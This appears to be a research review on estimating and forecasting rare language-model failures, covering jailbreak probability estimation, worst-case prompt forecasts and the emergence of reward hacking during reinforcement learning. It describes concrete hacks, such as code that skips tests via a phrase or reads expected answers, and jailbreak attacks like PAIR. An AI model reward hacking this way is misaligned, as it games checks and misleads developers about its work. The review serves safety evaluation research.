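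For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three stages each had a probability of one in ten, and 33.5 percent of the last group reached the final threshold. Multiplying these probabilities gave an estimate of about one in 3,000, using 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 percent. Both models ran at their providers' normal sampling settings, so the estimates reflect randomness in the answers as well as in the prompts.

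In all four comparisons with direct counting, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 percent interval. But none of the events in the study was extremely rare. The smallest estimates were around one in 10,000, and in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the fault, so the researchers used direct counting instead. Eshra and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to the range they checked.

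The prompts are very unlike those of real users. The program draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents its tokens. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the tokens together, without any step to make them form a sentence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts.

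The results depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron Nano 9B, an open model from Nvidia, produced overlong answers to 54.5 percent of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to only 0.93 percent when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Prompt length also affects the results. With the same Qwen surrogate, the estimate for Qwen3-14B fell from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent as the prompts grew from 20 tokens to 80. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often these faults occur in use.

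### SCARCE

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. There is no obvious way to measure how close an answer is to breaking those rules, so they take a score from inside the judge, Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The score is how far Llama Guard's activations for the answer lie along the direction in which they vary most.

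A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak, so SCARCE estimates the probability of a high score and then corrects it:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. If the probability of a high score is 0.0002, with 60 percent precision and 75 percent recall, the corrected probability of a jailbreak is 0.0002 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.00016. Measuring precision and recall requires a collection of labelled jailbreaks, which a tester won't have for a behaviour nobody has seen.

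For an attack called PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts to break down another, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate to within 2.6 percent. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42 percent. It fell to 2.9 percent after they measured precision and recall again.

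SCARCE also comes with a mathematical guarantee that, under the method's assumptions, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the estimate will ever exceed 20 times the true value. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, which is the more worrying error.

The jailbreaks in this study are rare only because of an assumption about users. Wang and colleagues suppose that a fraction η of users are attackers and that the rest never cause a jailbreak, so

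rate across all users = η × rate under attack.

The attacks succeeded 5 to 25 percent of the time. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is between one in 20,000 and one in 4,000. Measuring this by sampling from all users would take millions of conversations. A tester can instead measure the success rate among attacks alone and multiply it by η, the fraction of users who are attackers. If attacks succeed 10 percent of the time, about 900 independent attacks are enough to measure that rate to within 10 percent of its value. The researchers calculate their reference values in essentially this way. The uncertain number is η, which SCARCE doesn't estimate.

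### Do the prompts resemble real use?

A probability over inputs applies only to the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Suppose some type of prompt always makes a model fail, and makes up one in a billion random token strings but one in 10,000 real requests. A perfect estimate for random strings would understate the risk to users by a factor of 100,000.

None of these studies uses a distribution close to real use, although SCARCE's attacks are realistic. Their results are evidence about estimation methods but provide little evidence about how often any of the models would fail in a product.

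An unrealistic distribution of prompts can still help a developer compare two versions of a model. If the failure rate on the same set of random prompts rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, training has changed the model, even though neither figure is the rate users would see. If the rate stays the same, the developer learns much less, because training may have changed the model's behavior only on prompts that this distribution almost never produces.

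The Alignment Research Center wants a distribution for a different purpose, which is to find out whether a model would ever deliberately cause a catastrophe. The distribution has to give some probability to the inputs that would trigger one, but it doesn't have to match how often they occur. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs would include every dangerous one. The Center concedes that most of the catastrophic inputs in it might be highly unrealistic, so a low estimate would be weak evidence about the realistic ones. When someone at Hilton's talk asked why an ordinary distribution should tell us about an adversarial one, Hilton replied that testers would still have to think of plausible situations, as they do when they search for failures today.

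Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define the inputs. A developer could train a model on real conversations to write prompts like those of users. Its token probabilities would supply the P(x) that importance sampling needs. It could also write prompts that no user has sent yet, whereas OpenAI's deployment simulation is limited to conversations that users have already had. But a log of a million conversations contains almost no information about a prompt that users send once in a hundred million requests. For the rarest prompts, the developer would have to trust the prompt-writing model's probabilities without a way to check them against the log.

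## Can a small test forecast a large deployment?

A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to people who send a hundred million. Some of those prompts will probably be riskier than any in the test, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person on one street. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, devised a way to forecast how risky the worst ones will be. They measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt, see how it rises among the ten riskiest, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

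The forecast extrapolates only over prompts, so the developer still needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, either read from the model's token probabilities or estimated by a method such as importance sampling. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts are random draws from the same source.

Jones and colleagues forecast worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. If the prompts are attempts to get instructions for a poison, this is the success rate of the best attempt. They also forecast behaviour frequency, the share of prompts above a risk threshold, and aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer across the n prompts.

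All three depend on the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one prompt in n. With 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest probability estimates Q(100), and the highest roughly estimates Q(1,000). That is too few prompts to estimate Q(100,000) directly, so it has to be forecast.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

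ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. The score can take any value, so extending a trend in it never produces a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. In other words, each extra point of score makes prompts rarer by the same factor.

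This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the chance that the highest draw exceeds x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set the location and the spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is a tiny number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost exactly ε. The chance is therefore about e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. The upper tail of the individual scores has the same shape.

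The straight line is mainly an empirical claim, because the theory doesn't require the scores to belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues expected them to by analogy with training, where a model's average loss falls as a power of the computation spent. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar law.

To forecast for n prompts, set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score:

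ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints this formula with a minus sign before b, which is a slip. The correct version appears in a later study of the method by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

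### A worked example

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line here passes through those two points instead of being fitted to the ten highest. With base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ of the highest probability | Highest probability |
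|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be 99 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. About one prompt in 51,000 should have at least a 1 percent probability of producing a bad answer, and about one in 2.4 billion should have at least a 50 percent probability. To estimate aggregate risk, the program gives each of the n prompts a random rank and looks up the probability for that rank in the test data, or on the line for the rarest ranks. It then combines the probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one bad answer averages about 12 percent. That is seven times the forecast for the single worst prompt, because the risks from many moderately risky prompts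 add up.

Suppose these figures describe a new version of a model, and each probability was a hundred times lower in the old version. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly turn up nothing bad from either version. But the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would rise from about one in 2,400 for the old version to one in 60 for the new one. So the forecast gives a developer an idea of what a shift that sampling misses could mean in a large deployment, provided the line holds.

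### How accurate were the forecasts?

The first experiments concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned only to be helpful to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The prompts for each substance were meant to draw out a piece of information about making or handling it. They removed prompts that already contained the answer, then measured the probability of one fixed sentence giving the information, or of its key word after the rest of the sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

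They divided the prompts into small test sets and separate large "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then made forecasts from the test sets and checked them against the deployment sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, which they call the log-normal method.

The second set of experiments used system prompts that weren't attacks. Claude wrote about 100,000 of them for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, varying the tone and level of detail. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option.

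The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Experiment | Measure | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

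The baseline does worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in the estimated number of prompts that cross a threshold. Wu and Hilton's bell curve was also inaccurate at the extremes.

Jones and colleagues used 900 misuse prompts to forecast worst-query risk across 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

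The forecasts of misuse were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Overestimating misuse is safer than underestimating it, but it is still a bias. In a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecast reached further ahead.

The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because many test sets already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned option more likely than not. When Jones and colleagues kept only the cases without such a prompt, the error for worst-query risk rose to 0.19, against 0.28 for the baseline. For averages over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also caution that a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

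### Sampled answers instead of fixed texts

Nearly all of these forecasts used the probability of a fixed text as a stand-in for the behaviour, which has the drawbacks already described. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where bad answers were scarce, and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere.

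The ten-point line still forecast worst-query risk well, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When the highest probability was below one half in the test but above it in the larger set, the forecast was above one half 75 percent of the time.

This is the most realistic experiment, but it provides little evidence about very small probabilities. With 100 answers per prompt, the smallest nonzero rate a tester can record is 1 percent. The check therefore shows that the line can extend from prompts that sometimes fail to prompts that often fail, but not that it can start from one in a million. The largest set also had only 10,000 prompts, and an answer can contain the key word without being useful to anyone.

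Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed texts with importance-sampling estimates of the whole behaviour. That would let a tester start the line from much smaller probabilities, although they didn't try the combination.

### New wordings of the same request

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to study unseen prompts. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the risk of every paraphrase. The request about xenophobic attitudes was one of several with a huge jump in estimated risk. On Phi-4, the estimated risk for the request about belittling someone because of their gender rose from one in 200 billion to about one in 670.

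The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance, so Angell and colleagues checked these jumps. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and to the riskiest paraphrase. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
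| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So the risk of one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. A large collection of wordings is a better guide. Angell and colleagues randomly chose 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases as a test set and used them to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is

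1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 2 percent of the test prompts exceed the threshold, there is an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it. The predictions matched the results well at several thresholds.

This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula doesn't extrapolate, so if no test prompt exceeds a threshold, it predicts that no new prompt will. The random split also put paraphrases of practically every request in the test set, so the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests already in it. Holding out whole requests would have been a harder test and closer to what happens after a release.

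### Ten points and a missing kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum found that some of the ten-point line's errors come from luck. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds, but the true share could easily be anywhere from one in 330 to one in 19,500. In the worked example, if the riskiest test prompt had a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18 percent instead of 1.7 percent. Fitting ten points reduces this effect, but Schwarzer and Niekum show that the remaining noise makes forecasts too high on average, which probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

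Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test set, and suggest adding estimates of uncertainty. When they averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets, the error fell from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude, but a developer with only one test set can't average this way.

A second source of error is that the tail may not be straight. The forecast is too high if the scores level off near a ceiling, because the line continues past it, and too low if the scores rise faster and faster. Fitting the line to more points reduces the noise but brings in more ordinary prompts, which may not lie on the same line.

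The most dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model comply half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The forecast in the worked example would still be 1.7 percent, but the true figure would be at least 50 percent. No method that uses only the ordinary prompts could do better unless their scores carry information about the rare ones.

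Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real prompts, which makes their study the closest thing to an independent replication. They used 85,601 prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and measured the probability that a model would start its answer with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

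This was a severe test because it used 44 prompts, less than half the smallest number Jones and colleagues used, and because the figures describe each model's worst case. But more prompts don't reliably fix the problem. On a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000, so a developer couldn't correct for the bias with a fixed margin.

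The prompts may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Real users' prompts are more varied than those of Jones and colleagues, who generated all their misuse prompts for a substance from one set of instructions. A small sample of their prompts therefore probably contained most of the kinds of prompt in the full set.

### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. During training, their program repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, uses the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

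They tried this on a game in which the model must keep a password secret. A few prompts are strong attacks, too rare to appear in most of the small test sets. On passwords the model hadn't trained on, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and leaks became far less likely.

Training can make the forecast accurate by making the model worse, as happened in a version without a safeguard. The forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak on new passwords rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The safeguard lets a prompt's score influence training only in the direction that would lower that score.

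After the first attempts at training on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models answered even ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left a small Qwen model answering normally. The method has only been tried on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also requires the developer to score deployment-sized sets of prompts during training, so it best suits developers who expect to need many forecasts later.

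### Does the line describe the model or the prompts?

A power law across prompts may reflect the mix of prompts more than the model. If a developer added thousands of mild prompts to the test, risky prompts would become rarer and the forecast would change, even though the model stayed the same.

Jones and colleagues compared attack prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were riskier, and the risk of the worst one also grew faster as the number of prompts increased. The researchers used forecasts to choose which model would produce the riskiest prompt for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

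Eshra and colleagues likewise describe their own estimates as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. A forecast of "the model's worst-case risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. As with random prompts, this matters less when comparing two versions of a model, although the developer would still have to trust that each line holds beyond the range of the test.

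### When users change

Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the prompts after release differ from those in the test. They accept that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. But they argue that past prompts are probably representative for many kinds of risk, so a developer can build the test from earlier usage or a small public trial. They also propose that the developer keep forecasting after release, using the highest elicitation probability so far as a warning signal and refitting the line as new prompts arrive.

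Even a small change in usage can matter, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail. The trick that appears in one prompt in 10,000 would create such a difference if people discovered it only after release. In the password game, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment contained the others.

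The best evidence from real products concerns more common failures. Williams and colleagues compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulated deployments with the rates after release, for each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2.

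Williams and colleagues separated the sources of forecast error by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than from changes in users. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave usable forecasts, with an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. Outside testers could therefore make rough forecasts of common failures without the company's data.

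Forecasts of this kind can be accurate partly because rates of behaviour stay stable from one model to the next. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But it beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

These simulations are too small to test the far tail. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling over prompts. They add that this could still fail if a new model has new abilities or tools, because the old conversations may not contain the prompts that would lead the model to misuse them.

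## Does a rising small probability predict a common behaviour later in training?

The forecasts in the last section concern a finished model that receives more prompts. A model can also become riskier as training continues. If the elicitation probability of a bad behaviour rises from one in a million last week to one in 100,000 this week, the developer will want to know whether the behaviour will be common by the end of training.

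This concern is greatest in reinforcement learning, where each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring is rarely perfect, so a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might add a command that ends the tests early and reports success.

### How a rare hack can take over

Reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviours it samples, and a behaviour with probability p appears on average once in every 1/p rollouts. A training run is therefore unlikely ever to reward the behaviour if it draws far fewer than 1/p rollouts, and almost certain to reward it if it draws many more.

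Suppose a hack starts with a probability of one in 100,000, and each training step draws 1,000 rollouts. Suppose also that the odds of hacking double after every step in which at least one hack earns a reward, and otherwise stay the same.

| Training steps (average) | Steps that rewarded a hack | Probability of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 190 | 4 | 0.016% |
| 202 | 7 | 0.13% |
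| 206 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 209 | 13 | 7.6% |
| 213 | 17 | 57% |

A developer who sampled 100 rollouts at step 202 would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no hacks. Eleven steps later, most rollouts would be hacks. Someone who could measure the probability of a hack directly would have seen it rise sixteenfold by step 190.

The doubling is an assumption, but the usual algorithms favour rare successes. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that a successful answer then gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of successes. If a hack is the only success in a group of 16, it gets a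 weight of about 3.9 and each other answer gets about −0.26.

Mroueh also proves that in an idealised version of GRPO, the probability of success settles above its starting value, provided it doesn't start at zero. But this version averages over all possible answers, so it never misses a rare success by chance. Real runs face the sparse-reward problem, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) derives that the expected squared size of an update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. When p is 10^−5, the expected squared size is about 1/25,000 of its maximum, which occurs when half the answers succeed.

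*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which four training methods never earned a reward on a task that the starting model could not solve even occasionally. When the starting model succeeded about 20 percent of the time, all the methods learned the task.

### One success is seldom enough

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues tested the 1/p argument directly in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles, such as opening a locked chest with a key. When the key has failed twice, the best move is usually to try another tool, such as a hammer. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then trained the models further with GRPO.

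Models were more likely to learn to switch tools when more groups were expected, before the run, to contain at least one answer that switched and won. Across 400 runs, about one in ten learned to switch when this expected number was 10, about half when it was 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80. If successes are rare, almost every one falls in a different group, so a run needs about 35/p rollouts for an even chance of learning the behaviour, where p is the probability that a rollout succeeds. For a probability of 10^−5, that is 3.5 million rollouts, compared with the 100,000 expected to produce a single success.

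Below this threshold, the hammer's probability usually fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key worked most of the time and training kept rewarding it. The worked example leaves out this effect. None of the 90 runs learned the switch when it had appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the original games. At the one-in-232 level, however, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many rollouts.

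Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle and 53 learned it for all nine. The same starting model could succeed in one run and fail in another, so even an exact starting probability would give only the odds that the behaviour becomes common. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and to models with at most 85 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, raised the figure two- to threefold. Switching was a desirable behaviour, but GRPO responds only to rewards, so the same pattern should hold for a reward hack.

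Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes similar experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, which had already learned from ordinary text. In each experiment, the company asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word, using a different word each time.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
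|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, which supports using the starting probability as a predictor. But the first three percentages match one, two and three sightings in 640 stories, so the true rates at the low end could be quite different. The experiment also can't support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is too rare for training to exploit, because each run drew only 12,800 rollouts. A word with a probability of 10^−5 would have had about a 12 percent chance of appearing even once.

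The difficulty of the task also affected how quickly a hack spread. In another experiment, Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" while openly asking for text that met a list of requirements. When the model had to meet every requirement to earn the reward for the requested task, which it almost never did, half its answers contained the word after 38 steps. When it could earn partial credit for seven of the requirements, reaching half took 77 steps. A hack apparently spreads faster when the model has little to gain from improving at the real task.

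### Measuring the trend before hacking is common

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether estimates of small probabilities could predict which exploits a model would learn. It generated 1,200 coding problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem had a flawed checker that accepted one kind of exploit and a secure checker that didn't. The prompt contained a hint about the flaw. One flawed checker skipped all its tests if the code contained a certain phrase. Another left the expected answers where the submitted program could read them.

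EleutherAI fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20b on 14 kinds of exploit, saved checkpoints along the way, and tested them on 10 other kinds. (It discarded the remaining two because their problems were poor.) To estimate how likely each checkpoint was to exploit a problem, it used importance sampling with a method it calls reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model, the "donor", on problems followed immediately by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
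2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still produced exploits about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning generally revealed the intention.
3. Give the first few words of this reasoning to the model under test and let it continue.
4. Weight each resulting exploit in the usual way, using the two models' probabilities for those opening words.

Because the donor's training did not target its reasoning, that reasoning should still resemble the original model's. The results support this. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the tested model and led to exploits 4.1 percent of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 and led to exploits 0.5 percent of the time.

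The table compares the estimates with direct counts, for which EleutherAI mostly used 64 rollouts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^−9 | 2.9 × 10^−4 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10^−5 | 3.0 × 10^−3 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10^−8 | 4.5 × 10^−3 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

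The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last three are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the counted rate rose. The counted rate at checkpoint 1 is rough, since it comes from about two exploits in 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far smaller than the error in the estimate.

The estimates were low for the same reason as in the scam-email example, where the proposal model rarely wrote the most common kind of bad answer. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the counted exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits contained no such words, compared with 16.7 percent of the 192 at checkpoint 44. In many early exploits, ordinary reasoning seems to have accidentally produced code that fooled the checker.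 The donor's openings led to deliberate exploits, so the estimates mostly missed the accidental ones.

### Can the slope predict what emerges?

EleutherAI then ignored the size of the estimates and used only their slope over the first two or three checkpoints to predict whether the model would ever exploit a given kind of problem more than 10 percent of the time. Six of the 16 cases passed that threshold. The other ten were two kinds of exploit in the exploit-trained model and the cases from control training on other data.

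| Measure whose slope makes the prediction | AUROC, two checkpoints | AUROC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with the donor's reasoning | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling with reasoning written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of sample exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The AUROC scores of 0.90 and 1.00 are less impressive than they look, because a measure could score 0.90 just by separating the model trained on exploits from the control. The six positive and ten negative cases form 60 pairs, and in 48 of them the negative case comes from control training. Such a measure would rank those 48 correctly and, if it ordered the rest at random, about half of the other 12. A score of 1.00 also requires ranking two rare kinds of exploit below six common ones within the same model, which a random ordering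 would do one time in 28.

EleutherAI acknowledges that the experiment mainly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models trained on something else, and that two negative cases from the exploit-trained model are too few for a confident conclusion. The control data also differed from the exploit problems in style and content, which made the two kinds of model even easier to tell apart.

The result for plain log-probabilities is more discouraging because they failed even this easy test. One possible reason is that EleutherAI placed the sample exploits straight after the prompt, without the reasoning the model normally writes first. Another is drift, since the control training may also have made exploits much more likely, as harmless fine-tuning did for misaligned texts in Nadaf's experiments.

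The most serious limitation is that EleutherAI used supervised training, which gives the model examples of exploits to imitate. The model didn't have to produce an exploit by chance before training could reinforce it, so the experiment doesn't test the 1/p argument. EleutherAI chose supervised training because it was cheaper and more predictable, and because of software problems with reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's earlier post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reported that reinforcement learning had produced less hacking than the group expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack from one coding problem to another.

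The method also needs sample exploits to train the donor, so it could miss hacks that the developer hasn't thought of. Those are the hacks the scoring program is most likely to allow.

### Similar starts, different outcomes

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used real reinforcement learning and found little warning at the start of training. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. Two involved advice about harmful habits such as heavy drinking, and the third involved political opinions. The reward was another model's estimate of how much each user would like the reply. Half the users wanted encouragement or agreement, while the rest were more open to caution or balance. The researchers measured how much more each model gave in to the first group than to the second.

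In a therapy setting, the Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no difference between the groups. By the end of training, the 4-billion model was more harmful than even the two smallest models, while the 7- and 14-billion models were far less harmful. The researchers conclude that a model's susceptibility can't be detected from its initial rollouts.

That conclusion is too strong for the sample they used. They drew 100 rollouts per setting from each starting model, and even if all 100 were clean, the failure rate could still be 3 percent. A full training run used only 3,000 rollouts, so the harmful replies it reinforced can't have been extremely rare, unless they developed gradually from milder ones. A larger initial sample might have included some.

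Eshuijs and colleagues also used teacher forcing to measure how much less probable harmful replies were than safe ones under each model before training. Within a model family, more capable models generally gave harmful replies lower relative probability in all three settings. Yet after training, larger models were less harmful in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) and more harmful in the other two (0.81 and 0.72). A low initial probability of harmful text therefore didn't reliably keep a model from becoming harmful. This test is indirect, because the researchers compared the probabilities with model size and capability, not with the harm each model did after training.

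### Predicting onset from the training recipe

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking becomes common during training. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of model and training settings. In most runs, the model could cheat by writing its own test function. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

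A higher initial hacking rate didn't necessarily lead to an earlier onset. With the same starting model, onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Drawing more rollouts could make onset earlier, consistent with the 1/p argument. Onset also tended to be earlier when training started with easy problems, perhaps because the model then trained on the hard ones together, when honest solutions were too rare to compete with hacks.

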